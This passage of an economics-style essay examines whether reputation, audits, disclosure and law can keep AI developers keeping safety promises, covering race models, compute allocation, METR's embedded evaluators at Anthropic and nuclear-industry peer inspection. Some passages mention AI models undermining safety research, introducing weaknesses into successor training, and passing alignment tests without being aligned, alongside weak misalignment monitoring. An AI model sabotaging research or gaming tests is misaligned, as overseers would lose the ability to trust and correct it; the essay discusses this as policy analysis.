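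A game like this can show that people take risks to catch up even when they have no shareholders, no staff to pay and no personal ambition to build AI. That makes it harder to blame racing entirely on the character of the people who run AI companies. But it can't show how often companies would do the same. The players could see every move their opponent made, which developers can't, and they had no customers to lose. Only the winner could have a disaster, but a real developer in second place could too. Players also fell behind partly because of their own earlier choices, so the experiment doesn't conclusively show that being behind caused the shortcuts.

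### AI that does AI research

The capability jump people discussed most in 2026 is AI that can do AI research without much human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes a future stage called "closing the loop", in which AI agents could become capable enough to build and train new models. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

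A sudden gain in capability could make a short delay set a developer back much further. If two developers' research speeds double every six months and one is three months ahead, the leader works about 1.4 times as fast as the other. If automated research shortened the doubling time to one month, the same three months would make the leader eight times as fast. A developer that spent three months on safety tests would then lose much more ground than it does today for the same tests.

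Customers would also find it harder to punish a developer for skipping safety tests. The most important tests would come before the developer lets a new model work on the company's code and computers, long before any customer can try the model.

Anthropic described a similar pressure in its prospectus, which Mowshowitz read as a plan to close the loop or lose to rivals. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company says its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. The company also warns that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It thus describes both the pressure to move fast and the likely harm to safety if it does.

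Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. This is consistent with the race models, in which a careful developer ends up with almost nothing if its rival is careless.

Yet automated research also gives a developer a selfish reason to be careful that doesn't depend on reputation. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Nolan reports that if those models misbehaved, they could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. A company that hands its research to an untested model could therefore ruin its next product. This risk should encourage it to run the tests that protect its research, though it may still neglect those that protect only outsiders.

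### Why there may be no jump

Progress may be fast without being sudden. Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* quotes Anthropic's June paper as saying that self-improving AI is "not inevitable". The paper reports that Claude could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes in early 2024, 90 minutes in early 2025 and 12 hours a year later. Those are increases of roughly 22-fold and then eightfold, but they came in a series of releases, and customers could try each new model. If demand for trustworthy AI grows along with the temptation to rush, the developer keeps its promise, as in the third row of the earlier table.

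The leading developers may also stay close in capability. A permanent lead worth just over 1 a year was enough to make a developer break its promise, but a lead that rivals can copy is worth much less overall. If it lost half its value every year, it would have to be worth about 5.7 in its first year to have the same effect. Amodei says the leading American developers have stayed within a few months of one another, but a few months may matter more once AI does the research.

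Buyers may also refuse a powerful system that doesn't work reliably. Suppose rushing a new model to market would earn the imaginary developer 25, but with a 30% chance that buyers find it too unreliable and the developer loses 20 of that. The expected gain is 19, slightly below the limit, so the developer does the safety work. This argument is good for coding agents that delete files, but weaker for a model that the developer wants mainly for its own research, or one that works perfectly for its buyers and is dangerous to everyone else.

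Even if no jump ever comes, a developer that wrongly expects one has the same reason to skip its tests.

### What if customers gave up some computing power?

A developer in a race doesn't want to shift computing power to safety research from the capability research that keeps it ahead, but it could take the power from its customers instead. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this choice for a developer that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed, the modeled developer takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts.

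The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Each month spent running a powerful system adds to this risk, and so does each step up in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both sources of risk from then on, so it helps most when the developer does it early, before the most dangerous systems exist. Slowing capability research gives this knowledge more time to build up, but it also means running each risky system for longer.

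In the main case, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during those 18 months, or about two months' worth. The extra safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51% if it would have been 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it would have been 25%. In both cases, it removes nearly half of the cumulative hazard over the period. The scenario assumes the full-speed risks, so these figures are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

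Every new capability still arrives on its original date, so the developer doesn't fall behind. Cutting capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point in the rules that Gan tested. Fixing the shares in advance also gives up little, unless safety research turns out to advance capability too. A developer that fixed them before a jump in capability would have a plan to follow when the temptation came, although it could still abandon it.

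But in Gan's model a regulator chooses the shares, and a rival appears only as a deadline. A developer acting alone would lose sales. If the lost services cost the imaginary developer 11.5 a year, its safety bill would rise from 10 to 21.5 and its trust rent would fall from 20 to 8.5, so it would break the promise. To prevent that, customers would have to accept less service and pay about 13.8 a year more. Some would probably go to a rival that offered full service at the old price.

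Sometimes customers lose less if the developer takes compute from capability research instead of from them. It depends on how much of the research compute could serve customers once the research was finished. If nearly all of it could, customers lose a lot when the research is delayed, and in the main case it is better to take compute from them now. The reverse is true if research uses more than about 64% of the developer's compute. Gan reports that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, cutting capability research would hurt customers less, but it would delay the developer's next model while its rivals kept going.

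## Can audits, disclosure and law support what reputation cannot?

A regulator could make every developer accept the same safety costs, so a careful one would no longer lose sales to a careless rival. Formal rules can also strengthen an informal promise without replacing it. An inspection makes customers more likely to hear of a breach, and a fine makes the breach more expensive. Suppose the imaginary developer must pay 50 if the outside check catches it skipping safety work. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine adds 5 to the average cost of cheating. A trust rent of about 5.2 would then be enough for the developer to keep its promise, compared with 10.4 without the fine.

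But a rule can also weaken a promise by making it less harmful to lose customers' trust. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) studied a firm that can reward workers both for results that a court can verify and for good work that only the firm can judge. An imperfect formal bonus can help the firm keep its informal promise. If the formal bonus works nearly well enough alone, however, the firm can break its informal promise and still do well, so workers have no reason to trust that promise. Schmidt and Schnitzer (1995) similarly found in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Contracts* that people have less to fear from a quarrel when they can fall back on a formal contract.

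### When the fallback improves

Suppose a law makes every developer spend 2 a year on basic safety work, and inspectors enforce it perfectly. Customers now know that even a developer that broke its promise still does the basics. They will pay such a developer 14 a year more than before, which leaves it 12 after the cost of the work, so the trust rent falls from 20 to 8. Dropping the rest of the promised work saves 8, but at the baseline a rent of 8 protects only 7.7 of spending, so the developer drops everything the law does not require.

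| Safety work the law requires | Trust rent | Saving from dropping the rest | Most the developer would spend to keep its promise | Total safety spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 10 | 19.3 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 7.7 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 5.8 | 10 |

In the last row, customers will pay a distrusted developer 20 more, of which it keeps 14 after the cost of the required work. The rent is even smaller than in the second row, but developers have little left to save by cheating. A rule is therefore risky when it costs developers little and reassures customers a lot, such as a certificate that every company can get.

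The timing of a rule also matters. *Hybrid Contracting in Repeated Interactions* (Ganglmair, Klix and Shin, 2025) studies two partners who know when their relationship will end. They cooperate early on because each can punish the other later. A contract that forces them to cooperate in the final stages, whatever happened before, removes that punishment, so early cooperation collapses. A looser contract that restricts their choices at the end but still allows punishment can keep them cooperating throughout. Similarly, if a safety law guaranteed every developer the same treatment in the years just before transformative AI, regardless of its record, developers would have less reason to build a good record now.

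### How a weak floor can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a minimum safety standard, or floor, can backfire even without any reputation to damage. They analyze a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it, for instance for medical screening. The developer sets the AI model's initial level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. The two companies share revenue that grows with the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety improvement it makes, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost.

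In the simplest case, revenue equals the safety level and the companies split it equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5 and each earns 0.1875. Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. The developer can then stop investing, because the specialist would rather do all the work than lose the business. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and safety falls to 0.49.

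That drop is small, but the same formulas can produce a larger one. If the companies split the revenue equally, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the developer to stop investing, so a floor just above 0.375 would cut safety by about a quarter. A lower floor would change nothing, and one above 0.5 would raise safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor reduces safety.

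Floors for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Without regulation, both would have liked this outcome, but the specialist would have done less than it promised once the developer had invested. The law enforces a promise that the specialist could not credibly make in a single deal. This may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

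In Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their chatbots, even a weak floor for the agencies never reduces the total amount of safety training. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer's earlier model to that model's quadratic costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer's model, the companies agree on how to split revenue before the developer invests, so the developer can leave the work to the specialist and still keep its share. In Tsoy's, the developer invests first and negotiates afterwards, and an agency that must spend a lot on extra training will pay less for the model.

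So a floor for the companies that use AI is safest when the developer's price depends on how much work it leaves to them. A floor for the developer itself avoids the problem in both models. Tsoy warns that a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market, and also assumes perfect enforcement, which no AI regulator is close to achieving.

### What California and the White House ask for

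Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. This turns some informal promises into formal ones. But each developer writes its own framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

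An official finding that a developer had broken its framework might hurt it far more than the fine. When British regulators announced that a company had wronged its customers or investors, the company lost much more from the damage to its reputation than from the penalty. SB 53 could do the most good by giving customers such a finding to act on. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of the law than the one that passed.

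The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

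A voluntary accord can still matter if breaking it would bring a law that the companies like less. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. This gives the signatories a reason to behave well, but only while they believe the threat.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic had already gone further than the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. They would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

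Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions but can make them remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

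METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October, but its reviewers had agreed to the work before the new arrangement and did not have this access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

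They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misbehaviour was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Customers who read only the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

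METR's November work drew on much more private information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

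Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely, but the public did not see most of the reasons for them. Readers now have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement because METR has no models to sell, but it makes METR's reputation much more important.

### Is a 4% chance of detection within reach?

If δ is 0.9, the imaginary developer keeps its promise when the outside check has at least a 4.2% chance per year of exposing skipped work. Six people with nearly the same access as employees should be able to reach that level for some kinds of safety work. For example, they could discover that a company had switched off its monitoring for a month by asking the staff who run it or by searching the logs.

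But after finding the problem, the evaluators also have to recognise it as a breach and tell the public. If each of these three steps has a 50% chance of success, the yearly chance of exposure is 12.5%, well above the level needed to deter cheating in the example. If each has a one-in-three chance, the yearly chance falls to 3.7%, which is too low to deter the developer from cheating.

Some lapses are hard even for the company to notice. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers related to chemical and biological risks. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap once it found it. But if the people who ran the safeguard missed it for most of a year, a small team of visiting auditors could easily have missed it too.

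Recognising evidence of a breach may be harder than finding it. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. She worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before companies have made claims clear enough to check.

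This also makes false alarms more likely, and the imaginary developer's promise can survive only a few. METR has so far avoided simple accusations. Its finding that Anthropic *might* have crossed a threshold probably describes the evidence fairly, but a customer would struggle to decide whether to leave because of it.

Embedded evaluators will be most useful when a company has written its promises precisely. They can check whether it kept the promised number of staff on monitoring or waited the promised number of days before using a model, but they can't settle whether its testing was adequate if nobody agrees on what adequate means.

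### Evaluators who need an invitation

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

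METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR criticised Anthropic again in October, and the company kept working with the evaluators. But the real test of METR's independence would be finding a danger that would force Anthropic to stop selling a model, and neither review found one.

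The imaginary developer's promise can hold even if the evaluator is not fully independent. If the evaluator has a 10% chance of finding skipped work but keeps quiet about half of what it finds, the chance of exposure is 5%, which is still enough. If it keeps quiet about 60%, the chance is 4% and the promise fails.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how large this problem can be. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories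 reduced their pollution.

AI developers could copy most of this. An industry fund could pay several evaluators and assign them by lottery, and a second team could repeat some of the work. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially, which removes the most obvious temptation to be lenient, but it still chooses whom to invite. If it stopped inviting METR after a critical report, customers could reasonably suspect why, but they would never learn that METR had softened a criticism to be invited back.

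### How nuclear plants police one another

The American nuclear industry built a stronger system after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. That December, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Joseph Rees's book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is named for the companies' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could close all their reactors.

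INPO keeps its plant grades from the public, but chief executives see one another's at a private meeting. An executive with a poorly run plant has to face peers whose businesses it endangers. Confidentiality also encourages plant staff to be frank with inspectors. INPO's work therefore doesn't depend on customers, most of whom could not have chosen another electricity supplier.

A bad grade also raises what a company pays its mutual insurer, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked much better once the commission had used that power. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

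Safety improved a great deal over the next two decades. Sudden automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, because federal regulation also became stricter and operators gained experience.

| The nuclear industry | AI developers in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| One body inspects every plant | Evaluators work with some companies, on terms each company negotiates |
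| Chief executives see one another's grades | No common grades exist |
| A mutual insurer takes the grades into account | No single insurer could cover the worst accidents |
| A permanent regulator licenses plants and can close them | The White House has shut down models, but no agency licenses developers |
| Most companies had little need to compete for customers when INPO began | Developers compete for customers, staff and the technical lead |

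AI developers could adopt common grades fairly quickly, but competition between them is harder to change. A nuclear company lost little by showing another how to run a safer plant. An AI developer that let rivals inspect its training methods might lose its lead, and Anthropic's redactions show that it takes this risk seriously. An AI version of INPO would probably need inspectors who did not work for rivals, which would remove some of the pressure that made INPO effective.

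The AI industry also hasn't had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island. The break-ins of 2026 alarmed many people, but developers don't seem to believe that the next accident at a rival would put them all out of business.

### A speed limit for everyone

In November 2026, Amodei proposed that federal law require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators at frontier developers. He also wants the 60-to-90-day wait mentioned earlier, as a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and government powers to control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He does not support stopping AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

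A legal wait has two advantages over a promise to be careful. Inspectors can check that a company waited, because its records should show when a new model first worked on its successor. The wait also applies to rivals. After a capability jump, the imaginary developer could gain 25 by skipping its tests, so it broke its promise. If a law made its rivals wait too, rushing would give it less of a lead. If that reduced the gain to 15, the developer would run the tests.

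The law would need to define "use" precisely, because an engineer who asks the new model to explain an error message is in some sense using it for development. A developer could also do no safety work during the 60 days, much as a company could spend its promised chip-hours on easy tests. A law that covered only American companies would also give foreign ones time to catch up. In response to this problem, Amodei proposes seeking cooperation with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips.

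Amodei also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes weakening developers' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Liability matters most for harm to strangers, whom reputation protects poorly, because it makes the developer pay for that harm. But a company can't pay more than it has, so liability would have little effect on the rarest catastrophes. Amodei and Mowshowitz both conclude that liability alone isn't enough.

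The essay is hard to reconcile with a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress earlier in the autumn. Calvin argued critically that the draft would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very difficult for the federal government to block a dangerous AI system. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a competing bill in some ways, but not clearly better than passing nothing. In terms of the earlier example, such a federal law could improve the fallback for every developer while removing stricter state rules. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. The next bill the company supports will show whether it has changed its position.

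OpenAI has broadly supported pacing. Altman responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, as Karpf reports, and so did Elon Musk. But OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about China. Mowshowitz says OpenAI has stopped supporting the chip export controls that Amodei considers essential.

Karpf objects that the companies shouldn't decide the pace at all, least of all the one that is winning. Mowshowitz supports most of the legislative ideas he discusses but considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. Both criticisms are compatible with a law, provided somebody other than Anthropic writes it. Congress may be more willing to pass one in 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

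### When slowing down looks like a cartel

Until a new law is passed, developers that agree to slow down together could be violating existing antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

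The suspicion has some basis, because rivals could keep one another careful in the same way that a cartel keeps prices high. Whatever their reasons, companies that agree to release better models more slowly could also save money at their customers' expense. But American antitrust law requires proof of an agreement, and separate public statements in favour of slowing down are fairly weak evidence of one.

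Even a weak lawsuit can discourage developers from conversations they might need to have, such as comparing incidents, agreeing on what counts as a breach or learning whether rivals have really paused. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks. Altman said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. He is right about work that a company can do alone, but a pause that depends on rivals pausing too is much closer to what the subscribers alleged.

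Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance could let companies share information about accidents while forbidding them to discuss prices or release dates. A shared evaluator could also check whether every company had kept its promise without revealing any company's plans to its rivals.

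Developers run much less legal risk if they ask for a law together. American courts generally protect companies that jointly petition the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. And if Congress sets the waiting period, each developer has to obey it whether or not it trusts its rivals.
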